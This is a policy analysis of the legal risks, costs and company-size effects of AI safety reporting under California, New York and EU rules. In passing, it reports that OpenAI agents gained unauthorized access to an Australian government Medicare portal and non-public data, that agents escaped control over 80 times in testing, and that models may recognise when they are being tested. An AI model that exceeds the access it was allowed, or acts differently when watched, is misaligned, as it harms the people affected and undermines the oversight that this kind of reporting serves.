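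xAI has challenged a separate California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The same argument would be weaker against SB 53, because developers can redact trade secrets from the documents it requires. A secret could still get out if a drafter fails to recognize it, or if a rival pieces it together from several harmless-looking summaries.

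Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. It protects much less of a safety record than staff may assume. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that employees' communications with company lawyers could be privileged but the underlying facts were not. If the engineer at the invented developer emailed a lawyer about the grading fault, the email might be privileged, but the fault and the original test log would not be.

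Hiring a consultant through a law firm may not keep the consultant's report from people who sue. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One received a report from the security firm Mandiant, arranged through the bank's outside lawyers. A federal judge ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators. An AI developer's risk review also has a business purpose, since executives use it to decide whether to release a model.

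A developer can also lose privilege by sharing a lawyer's analysis with an outside reviewer or printing it in a report. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502, an intentional disclosure in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency waives privilege for other documents on the same subject only if fairness requires considering them together. Most federal appeals courts, including the one that covers California, have refused to let a company show a privileged document to the government and then withhold it from private plaintiffs. Lawyers therefore have good reason to keep legal advice and technical findings in separate documents, so that the company can share the findings without losing privilege over the advice.

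### What a company tells its investors

A company that sells shares to the public can also be sued by its investors. Section 11 of the US Securities Act lets them sue over a material misstatement or omission in the registration statement for a share offering, and they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of this document, called an S-1, in June 2026 and filed the public version on 26 October. OpenAI was also reportedly preparing an offering in June, and its filing may have been a confidential draft too. Investors can already compare Anthropic's S-1 with its safety reports.

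The risk section takes up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warns that people could sue over harm from its models and that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it also tells investors that releasing a model involves judging whether it is safe enough. The company cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify the abilities it should restrict.

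Several warnings concern the reliability of the tests behind system cards. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that, in an earlier draft, Anthropic called models' possible awareness of being tested "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The company also warned that some abilities might be discovered only after they had caused serious incidents. AI-assisted research might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

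Such warnings help a company argue that investors knew the risks, but not if they present something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a claim that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had misled investors by warning about possible security problems when it already knew of one. Anthropic warns that people might inadvertently disable its safeguards, which had already happened on its contractor platforms. It had disclosed that failure before it filed the S-1, so investors would find it hard to claim that the company had hidden it.

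A sincere opinion can also mislead investors. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration document could be misleading if the company left out important facts about how it had reached that opinion. A statement that "we believe the risk is very low" might mislead in this way if it rested on a staff survey with flaws that investors had no way of knowing about. No reported ruling applies this principle to an AI safety claim, so any view of how far it covers such claims is a prediction.

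### The risks of silence and delay

OpenAI's handling of an Australian incident is the clearest recent example of the harm from delay. One of its agents gained unauthorized access to a government portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August 2026 and told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. It later called its response "not good enough".

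The delay may not have broken any of the new AI reporting deadlines, because the incident may have fallen outside California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident and New York's law was not yet in force. But California's case against OpenAI now includes an allegation that the company's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, a legal risk that a lawyer checking only the reporting deadlines would have missed.

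A company that doesn't publish also lets others describe the problem first. On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) quoted press accounts, some of them from people familiar with OpenAI's practices, of disconnected monitoring systems and employees who struggled to keep up with the volume of test data. The officials concluded from "facts already in the public record" that OpenAI might have broken state and federal law.

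The missing information became part of the complaint in the November suit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office said it could not establish the full scope of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI had told the office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That count does not mean there were 80 cyberattacks, but without details outsiders cannot tell how serious most of the cases were.

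In September 2026 a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The commission can act against deceptive business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act, and it has long treated misleading omissions as deceptive. The investigation is not a finding that any of the companies broke the law.

Experience in medicine suggests that prompt disclosure can sometimes reduce legal costs. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no control group, and claims may have been falling elsewhere in Michigan. A hospital can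 also offer compensation to the patient it harmed, whereas an AI company that discloses a near miss has nobody to settle with and may be sued by a state.

### Does legal exposure make people write less down?

Lawyers have a reason to discourage candid records, since an engineer's worried message may later appear in a complaint. But there is little direct evidence of how often they do this inside AI companies. OpenAI's redacted replies to California show that the company was guarded once an investigation had begun, but they aren't evidence that its engineers stopped recording problems.

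The best evidence comes from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed dozens of people who deal with data breaches. They found that lawyers often told investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports, or not to write a final report at all, because a court might order the company to hand over what they wrote. Companies then had less information for preventing the next breach. AI developers face similar litigation and hire similar experts, so the same practices could easily spread to AI incident files.

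Aviation offers evidence that legal protection can greatly increase reporting. In 2001 Denmark made incident reports by aviation staff confidential and largely protected the people who filed them from punishment. *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (Nørbjerg, 2003) says that controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the year after. Some of that rise probably came from training and a simpler reporting system. The controllers had also feared punishment as individuals, whereas most AI lawsuits target companies.

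Staff sometimes leave a problem unrecorded because they don't recognize it, not because they fear legal consequences. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospital staff had failed to report 86% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. In most of the unreported cases, staff had not thought of the event as something they should report. Nobody had recognized Anthropic's contractor gap as a problem either, so protecting staff from lawsuits would not have prompted anyone to record it.

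The evidence on published AI reports is mixed. Anthropic disclosed the contractor gap in detail in August, while investigations of AI companies were under way. The threat of investor claims may also explain why its November filing was less reassuring about AI-assisted research than its system card. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi complained that the company played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment problems as ordinary business issues.

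A policy of writing nothing down also carries legal risks. Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant records, and a judge can punish it for destroying them. Destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a federal crime. A developer with no record of a decision would struggle to prove that a statement was reasonable, which SB 53's good-faith exemption requires.

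### Good-faith defences, confidential filing and whistleblowers

The good-faith exemption should help a developer that carefully reports an uncertain result and later turns out to be wrong. It is most useful to companies that keep good records, because they can show what they knew when they made the claim. Its main weakness is that it applies only under SB 53, so a company that qualifies could still have to defend the same statement under Florida's deceptive-practices law or in a suit by investors.

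Confidential filing protects secrets from rivals and attackers, and it keeps plaintiffs from quoting a report as soon as a company files it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made assessments of internal use public, and legislators adopted confidential filing as a compromise. But a court can still order the company to produce the facts in a confidential report.

Denmark went further by limiting punishment for the people who filed reports. The United States has a similar arrangement for pilots, who send their reports to NASA instead of the aviation regulator. The regulator cannot use those reports to penalize them, unless the reports involve accidents or crimes. SB 53 has no comparable protection for incident reports. Adding one would probably encourage developers to report more near misses. But it should not protect the underlying conduct, because a company could then escape responsibility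 for a reckless test by reporting it first.

Whistleblower protection makes it harder for a company to benefit from keeping quiet. SB 53 protects employees responsible for dealing with serious safety risks when they report certain dangers or violations to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these protections among the law's main parts. An employee who knows about the hypothetical developer's 31% result could therefore challenge a summary that gave only the 8% figure.

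But legislators removed contractors from this protection before passing the bill. A contractor who noticed the gap in Anthropic's biological filters could not have relied on SB 53 when reporting it, although other whistleblower laws might have applied.

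## How much time and money does reporting take?

Little public data exists on how many staff hours AI safety reports take. Outsiders can count a report's pages and the weeks between its draft and publication, and the US government once estimated the hours a similar filing would take, but each of these measures misses part of the work.

### Authors, weeks and pages

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) list four authors for *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* and two for its internal review. They finished their main draft on 20 August and published on 28 October, almost ten weeks later. They put completeness ahead of speed and did not aim for a highly polished text. They thought more time might have resolved some disagreements with the reviewers, but they didn't want to delay a report on such a timely subject.

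Those ten weeks are elapsed time, and the authors may have spent much of it on other projects. The list of names also leaves out anyone who looked up a fact or checked a redaction for them. Answering reviewers can take a lot of this unseen work. For the review of its February 2026 section on automated research, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and gave METR an unpublished supplementary document.

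Reports have also grown longer. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report ended at page 102, while the August edition had 186 pages. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, has 244 pages, according to hugobowne's *Overview*.

Page counts are a poor guide to effort, because a drafter can paste in last quarter's description of a safeguard in a minute and then spend a week arguing over whether to publish one number. Still, thezvi found almost everything in the August report meaningfully new, so Anthropic probably did not save much time by reusing text. He also described the report as rough to get through. Long reports take up readers' time too, which never appears in a developer's budget.

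### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies building the most powerful AI models should report to it every quarter. The proposal covered any company that used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model or acquired a very large computing cluster (Federal Register, 2024). They would email the department about their plans for the next six months, and the department would reply with questions about training, security, control of the model weights and the results of red-team tests.

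Companies would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an answer the department found incomplete, and 7 days to respond to requests for clarification.

The department estimated that all this would take 5,000 hours a year for the whole industry. It believed that between zero and 15 companies met the thresholds at the time, so the total is a poor guide to the burden on any one company. The average would be 333 hours a year (about 83 a quarter) with 15 companies, and 1,000 hours a year with five.

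The estimate covers reporting, including reporting red-team results, but not running the tests. The department did not convert the hours into dollars. It expected some companies to need only updates, because they had already answered a mandatory survey in January 2024.

President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. No company filed under the proposal, so nobody could compare the estimate with actual reporting hours.

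The proposed filings were more like California's confidential summaries of internal-use risk than like a system card. Companies would have answered set questions for a single reader, without having to redact a public version or satisfy an external reviewer. The estimate of 333 hours a year is probably far too low for a large developer that now writes system cards, state filings and a Model Report.

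Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, reports that the US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the department that it had significantly underestimated the work, even for the proposed rule. Peko Wan, the chief executive of a crypto payments company, suggested that each company would spend $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At $148 an hour, a market rate that Rinehart cites for cybersecurity consultants, that would pay for roughly 3,900 to 5,500 hours per company, about as many as the department had expected for the entire industry.

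Trade groups have an interest in a high estimate, and Wan's company does not build frontier models, but there is some reason to doubt the department's estimate too. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, examined 200 official estimates of paperwork costs. It found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Rinehart adds that many agencies rely on their analysts' personal judgment and rarely check an estimate once companies have begun filing.

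### Asking language models for a second opinion

Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, estimated these costs another way. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at companies subject to three sets of rules. Each model estimated the hours needed in the first year and in each later year.

The three sets of rules were the Commerce Department's proposal and two California privacy rules. One California rule requires companies to assess the risks of handling personal information, and the other requires them to tell people about automated decisions and let them opt out.

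| Rule | Official estimate, first year | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy risk assessments | 120 hours | 90–250 hours | 400–580 hours |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 hours | 80–300 hours | 450–730 hours |
| Commerce Department proposal | 333 hours, if 15 companies reported | 280 hours | Claude 1,140 hours; Grok 380 hours |

Rinehart's results support a narrower conclusion than his claim that the official estimates were systematically too low. ChatGPT's first-year estimate for the Commerce Department's proposal was below the official one, and so was most of its range for automated decisions. Claude's estimate of 1,140 hours looks high against the official average of 333, but the two would be close if only five companies had to report. The models' estimates were more consistently above the official ones for the privacy rules in later years. For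 the risk assessments, officials expected 18 to 36 hours a year, while the models' estimates ranged from 40 to 240.

A language model playing a compliance officer has no timesheets to draw on, and its answers may combine figures from law firms and consultants, some of whom sell compliance services. For the Commerce Department's proposal, the highest answer was four times the lowest, and Rinehart had no actual costs to check them against. He was inspired by a study that interviewed 1,052 people about their lives and then simulated them, but he did not base his own test on interviews with real compliance officers. He called all the estimates "heroic" and offered the models' answers as a gut check.

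Little of this carries over to frontier safety reports. The privacy rules could apply to as many as 52,326 businesses, most of which have never trained a large AI model. Rinehart's totals run into billions of dollars mainly because he multiplies modest costs by all those businesses. The hourly rates are more relevant. California's economists priced the 120-hour risk assessment at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. At the consultants' rate, the same assessment would cost $17,760. An AI developer that needs biologists and outside lawyers could see a similar increase in cost even if its report took no more hours.

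### The cost of testing and the cost of reporting

A careful developer would test its models for dangerous abilities even if it published nothing. So the cost of reporting should include only the work the developer does because outsiders will read the results.

The invented developer needed its test runs, regrading and red-teaming to decide whether the model was safe to release. The extra work for reporting began when the drafters turned the scores into a paragraph for outside readers. Security staff also argued over the 31% figure, lawyers compared the text with each state's requirements, and someone wrote the note explaining the redaction.

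Testing can take far more time and money. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological weapons because it could no longer make a strong enough case that the risk was low. Holden Karnofsky, who co-wrote the pilot report, later led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. He wrote in February 2026 that nine months of significant effort, including a well-funded randomized trial, had still not produced compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company deciding how strongly to protect its models would want that evidence even if it published no report.

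Writing reports faster cannot make up for a shortage of testing time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* uses system cards to compare how long outside testers had with each model. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days but had only three working days with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, expected the necessary experiments on Opus 4.6 to take a significant amount of time, so it gave Anthropic no formal assessment to include in the system card.

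A developer can report on a model without taking on the full cost of testing it. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered Model 2, although the company had not put that model through its full set of pre-release tests, according to The Next Web.

Some work is hard to classify as either reporting or ordinary safety work. When METR asked about training pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought, Anthropic had to investigate before it could answer. Those hours could be counted as reporting because a reviewer made the request. But the answer affected how far Anthropic could trust its own monitoring, so a careful company would have wanted it anyway. A developer can classify such work by asking whether it would still do the work if it no longer had to report to anyone. By that standard, counting a company's whole safety budget as the cost of disclosure would greatly overstate that cost.

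### A simple model of the yearly cost

The added cost of reporting has two parts. Some work comes round every year regardless of how many reports a developer publishes, such as following changes in the law, maintaining templates and training drafters. The rest comes with each report. In symbols:

*Yearly cost = F + (n × c)*

*F* is the fixed cost, *n* is the number of reports and *c* is the average cost per report. These costs exclude testing.

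Suppose the invented developer spends 4,000 hours a year on fixed work, about what two full-time employees work in a year. It also publishes six reports a year: four system cards and two reviews of all its models. Each report takes 1,000 hours, with 500 to gather and write up the findings, 200 for redaction and legal review, and 300 to answer reviewers and get approval. The total is 4,000 + (6 × 1,000), or 10,000 hours. At $150 an hour, this costs the developer $1.5 million a year.

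All these numbers are assumptions, and the 1,000 hours per report is especially uncertain. If the pilot report's four authors had worked on it half-time for the ten weeks after the main draft, that stage would have taken 800 hours, not counting the first draft or anyone else's time. The Commerce Department's estimate works out to 83 hours per quarterly filing. The table therefore changes one assumption at a time and uses a much wider range for hours per report than for the others.

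| Assumption (invented) | Low | Middle | High | Yearly cost at low value | Yearly cost at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed work | 2,000 hours | 4,000 hours | 8,000 hours | $1.2 million | $2.1 million |
| Number of reports | 3 | 6 | 12 | $1.05 million | $2.4 million |
| Work per report | 250 hours | 1,000 hours | 4,000 hours | $0.83 million | $4.2 million |
| Cost of an hour | $75 | $150 | $300 | $0.75 million | $3 million |

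The number of hours each report takes affects the cost estimate most, because nobody outside the companies knows it to within a factor of four. If it were known as well as the other inputs, the cost of an hour would matter most, since it multiplies everything else. Outsiders can already count a company's reports and make a reasonable guess at its wages, so a developer could greatly improve public estimates by publishing the hours it spent on a single report, divided into writing, redaction, legal review and answering reviewers.

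The model assigns every report the same cost, which is too simple. The first report in a new format probably takes longer than the fifth, and one that discloses a serious failure takes longer than one that discloses nothing new. The model also leaves out the cost of mistakes, such as a lawsuit over a misleading claim.

### What else could the staff be doing?

In the middle case, reporting takes as many hours as five full-time employees work. A large AI company can afford five more salaries but would have more trouble finding five more people who understand its biology tests.

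Karnofsky argues that some requirements in earlier versions of Anthropic's policy distorted its safety work by drawing effort away from other tasks. The policy set security standards for dangerous models, and Anthropic concentrated on a few measures to meet them, including limits on how fast data could leave its network. Karnofsky thought those limits were a reasonable bet, but he worried that the company had neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

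Karnofsky was more critical of the requirements for future models. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against government hackers once a model was capable enough. He saw no plausible way to achieve this in the time available without pausing AI development, possibly for years. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold could do Anthropic enormous commercial damage, so he felt strong pressure to conclude that models had not crossed it. However, he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

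This account comes from an insider who wanted the policy changed and led the work of changing it. Outsiders would find it hard to check because they cannot see which security projects Anthropic would otherwise have pursued. Someone who trusts AI companies less might also draw the opposite lesson, that a threshold that becomes uncomfortable just as a model approaches it may be working as intended.

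The argument gives little support to companies that want to publish less. Karnofsky objected to commitments to particular safeguards and the consequences of crossing a threshold. He favoured public risk assessment and was enthusiastic about Risk Reports. He thought they would be easier to write honestly if an unwelcome conclusion no longer forced the company to pause.

His own experience is also the best reply to the claim that reports waste specialists' time. He worked on Anthropic's 2025 report about its safeguards against weapons-related misuse. Just writing everything down meant collecting information from many parts of the company, and it gave staff a much better idea of their biggest weaknesses. Afterwards, when someone proposed changing the filters or exempting a customer from them, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update of the report.

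The sabotage pilot had similar effects. Bowman and colleagues substantially revised their account of how a model might cause harm, and the work supported training changes meant to keep the model's written reasoning honest and easy to monitor. METR's questions also exposed misunderstandings among Anthropic staff about how training had affected that reasoning.

A company could get some of these benefits by writing a thorough internal report and showing it to a reviewer in confidence, which would save the work of preparing a public version. But it wouldn't face the pressure of having to explain a weakened safeguard to the public. A company that already writes careful internal reviews would probably learn less from writing a public report than one whose evidence is scattered across chat messages and spreadsheets.

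These accounts all come from people who worked on the reports, and none compares the hours spent with the harm avoided. They are good evidence that writing a report can improve safety work, but a developer can't use them to judge whether its fourth report of the year will be worth another 1,000 hours.

### Sharing formats

The simplest way to save time is to reuse the same text across reports. Anthropic has found "considerable overlap" in the core requirements of the voluntary frameworks it has joined. A developer could keep one master record of each test, with its purpose, settings, results and limits, and draw on it for each report.

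A mistake in such a record can also spread to several reports. If the invented developer had entered 68.5% before its engineer found the grading fault, the wrong score could have reached its system card, its state filings and its Model Report. A badly designed form can mislead even when the entries are right. If the form had only one box for "score with safeguards on", a drafter would naturally enter 8% and have nowhere to put the 31% from the disguised questions.

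Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation Cards* that asking testers to fill in new forms by hand makes them repeat what they have already written for model cards. Few people have adopted this kind of documentation in the past.

### Extracting the results automatically

Reuel and colleagues try to avoid the extra forms by having software collect existing information. Their system takes descriptions of benchmarks (standard tests used to compare models) from a project in which a language model extracts details from papers and online repositories, then checks them for factual consistency. It takes test results from a shared database that can convert the logs of common testing tools. It then matches different names for the same model or test and flags missing settings and conflicting scores. The system can use partly completed records, so testers do not have to fill in every field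 first.

They applied it to more than 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result was missing. Where both outside testers and developers reported, the testers supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers supplied 0.0%. When more than one organization reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

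Software can't extract a setting that a developer never published, so the method would work better inside the company, where the original logs contain the settings. Even there, it would miss anything the logs don't record, such as why the team chose a particular threshold. Reuel and colleagues left such items to other records, because asking testers to supply them would have meant filling in forms again.

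Matching model names is risky for safety reports. The system has to recognize that "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" can refer to the same model. If similar software at the invented company treated the earlier checkpoint and the release version as one model, it would average their regraded scores of 66.5% and 72.5% to get 69.5%, just below the threshold for specialist review. The company could then conclude that the release version did not need the panel, even though each individual score was correct.

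The software also costs money to run. Suppose it saved the invented developer 100 hours per report and took 400 hours a year to maintain. The developer would save 200 hours a year if it wrote six reports, but lose 100 if it wrote only three.

Simple consistency checks may be better value for money. The *Evaluation Cards* paper gives the number of results as 101,843 in its abstract and 101,955 in its introduction. Software could find mismatches like this cheaply by comparing every number in a draft with the master record, and a person could then decide which figure was right.

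### Letting a model write the draft

An AI model can turn a table of results into readable paragraphs in seconds, but someone still has to check them. If a model halved the 500 hours the invented developer spends on gathering and writing for each report, and checking its work took an extra 100 hours, the company would save 150 hours per report, or 900 of its 10,000 hours a year. The saving is only 9% because the model wouldn't shorten legal review, arguments over redactions or the wait for an executive's approval.

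Errors in published cards suggest what the checkers should look for. The day after releasing its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation from Opus 4.6 that the card had credited to Mythos Preview. It also updated findings from Eleos AI Research, an outside group that studies AI welfare, to match the latest version of the group's report. In June, Anthropic corrected the Mythos 5 card, which described a grading change that the company had not yet made when it ran the tests.

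An AI drafter could easily make mistakes like these. It might attribute an answer in a transcript to the wrong model, or read a planning note and describe an intended change as finished. A reviewer skimming 200 pages might miss such errors because the text would read smoothly. The checker should therefore trace each claim back to the original log rather than rely on the AI's summary.

Models can also review drafts that people have written, as Mythos 5 did for part of Anthropic's August Risk Report. But such reviews save a developer little if the people who could act on them run short of time, as happened with that report.

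Automation could also remove some of the benefit of writing a report. Karnofsky and his colleagues learned where their safeguards were weak by gathering the evidence themselves. If a model gathers it and staff only approve the text, they may finish sooner but not notice what is missing. A developer could reduce that risk by having a model draft the routine tables and descriptions while its specialists write the safety argument.

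## Is the burden heavier for smaller developers?

Some reporting work, such as following changes in the law, takes about as long at a small company as at a large one, and a small company has fewer people to do it. California and New York therefore excuse smaller developers from most of their reporting duties, and the EU allows them simpler ways to comply. But the two state laws define smaller developers by revenue, so a start-up with low revenue can train one of the world's most powerful models without having to publish an assessment of the model's risks.

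### Who the laws cover

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun training a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The law's heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. That figure includes affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory owned by a large company counts as a large developer.

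A training run of that size cost roughly $70 million at mid-2024 prices. A frontier developer under the revenue limit may therefore still be well funded, and could have raised billions of dollars from investors.

The enacted text of SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, requires this kind of company to publish a transparency report with basic facts about its model, but not a summary of its risk assessments. It must report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and tell its safety staff about their whistleblower rights. It doesn't need a safety framework, an anonymous reporting channel for staff, or quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so California would have to use another law to fine a smaller one for breaking these rules.

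New York originally planned to cover well-funded start-ups more fully. Gluck explained in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the 2025 bill applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. It also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a model on a more powerful model's answers. According to Morrison Foerster, the 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue threshold.

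The final text from the New York State Senate uses California's 10²⁶ threshold and has no distillation clause. Only large developers face penalties or have to help pay for the new state office that administers the act. New York exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research on AI, while Gluck found no similar exemption in California.

The EU's rules on the most powerful models have no revenue threshold. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the computing threshold as posing systemic risk if it is equally capable. Open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

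Small companies may get easier terms under the EU Code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) says that simplified compliance should be possible for small and mid-sized companies, which may also be exempt from some reporting commitments. These companies can give less detail in their Model Reports, according to ISMS.online's *What's in the New EU AI Act General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Before the Code was final, the trade association ACT | The App Association complained that the third draft still sidelined small firms in practice.

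### Three developers under the same rules

Suppose three developers sell their products in California, New York and the EU. The first is the invented developer from the earlier sections, a large laboratory with 2,000 employees and revenue of $3 billion. The second is a start-up with 200 employees that has raised $1 billion and has annual revenue of $60 million. It has trained one frontier model, using slightly more than 10²⁶ operations. The third has 20 employees and fine-tunes (further trains) a model that anyone can download so that it can help hospital laboratories.

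| Invented developer | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory, 2,000 staff | All duties for large developers | Full duties for models with systemic risk |
| Start-up, 200 staff | Basic transparency report, incident reports and a ban on misleading statements | Full duties, possibly with simplified reporting |
| Fine-tuning firm, 20 staff | Probably none under these two laws | No duties as a model provider if its extra training is small enough |

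The start-up benefits most from the American exemptions. If its model got the same test results as the laboratory's, including the 31% on disguised questions, the start-up could publish only the basic facts, as long as it didn't mislead anyone about the danger. The laboratory would have to summarize the results in public.

Europe gives the start-up much less relief. The start-up's model is over the 10²⁵ threshold, so the company must assess the model's risks and, if it has signed the Code, send the AI Office a Model Report. It may be able to write a shorter report if it qualifies as a small or mid-sized company.

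The fine-tuning firm is outside the American laws because it hasn't used 10²⁶ operations itself. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's act.

In the EU, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train and the firm's fine-tuning took 10²². The limit would be 10²⁵ operations, 1,000 times what the firm used. If the firm couldn't find out or estimate the original figure, it could use a limit of a third of 10²⁵ instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.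 Its fine-tuning would be far below that limit too.

A company that crossed the limit would usually have to document only its own changes. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the company would take on all the duties for such models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

### The same work on a smaller payroll

The exemptions make more sense when the work of reporting is compared with the size of the staff. The table applies the earlier estimate of 4,000 hours of fixed work plus 1,000 hours per report to all three companies, as if they had the same duties and each published one report. It counts 2,000 working hours a year per employee.

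| Staff | Total working hours | Share spent on fixed work | Share including one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40,000 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 200 | 400,000 | 1% | 1.25% |
| 2,000 | 4,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.125% |

The share of staff time falls tenfold each time the staff grows tenfold, because the hours stay the same. Even if the large laboratory published six reports, they would take only 0.25% of its staff's time.

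The law can reverse this pattern. If the start-up operated only in the United States and spent 200 hours a year on its basic reporting duties, they would take 0.05% of its time, a fifth of the laboratory's share. If it also sold in Europe and needed 2,400 hours in total, its share would be 0.6%, more than twice the laboratory's. These hours are invented, but they show why a start-up's burden may depend more on where it sells its model than on how many people it employs.

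Payroll is also an incomplete measure of what a company can afford. At $150 an hour, 5,000 hours of reporting would cost $750,000, about 1% of the $70 million cost of a training run just large enough for SB 53 to cover. A start-up that can pay for that training can pay for the report, but it may have only two or three people who understand the safety tests well enough to write it. The fine-tuning firm might spend less than $750,000 a year on computing.

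### Do small firms have less to report?

A small company should need less time to write a report than a large laboratory. It usually has fewer models to describe and fewer ways of offering them to customers. Its drafters may sit beside the engineers who ran the tests, and it doesn't need separate redacted versions for different groups of staff. It is also less likely to have to explain a gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

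But the saving would have to be very large to equalize the burden. To match the large laboratory's 0.25%, the start-up could use only 1,000 hours a year for reporting, and the fine-tuning firm only 100. One ordinary report would take all of the start-up's hours and leave none for the fixed work.

The start-up would struggle to reduce some of the work. If its model might help someone make a biological weapon, the start-up needs the same kinds of experts and tests as the laboratory. A company that writes one report a year also has fewer chances to get faster at it.

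Releasing a model openly can make a report shorter because the developer has fewer monitoring results to include. It doesn't see most of what people do with the model on their own computers. This is a less reassuring reason for a short report, and the developer also can't recall the copies if it later finds a problem.

The objection is more convincing for the fine-tuning firm. The firm could reuse the original developer's account of the model and describe only its own changes, which is usually all the EU would require even if the firm passed the one-third limit. This assumes that the original developer published a good account and that the changes didn't undo the model's safeguards.

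### Does size predict disclosure?

Large companies have more people to write reports, but they don't always make clearer promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion and gave firm commitments higher scores than phrases like "we may consider".

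| Developer | Overall score | Risk identification | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
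| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 7% |

Cohere and the coding start-up Magic are among the smallest companies on the list, and both scored near the bottom. Their results fit the idea that small developers struggle to write detailed frameworks, but the other scores fit it less well. Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA have far more money than Anthropic or OpenAI but scored about half as high. Naver, a large South Korean internet company, scored lower than Magic.

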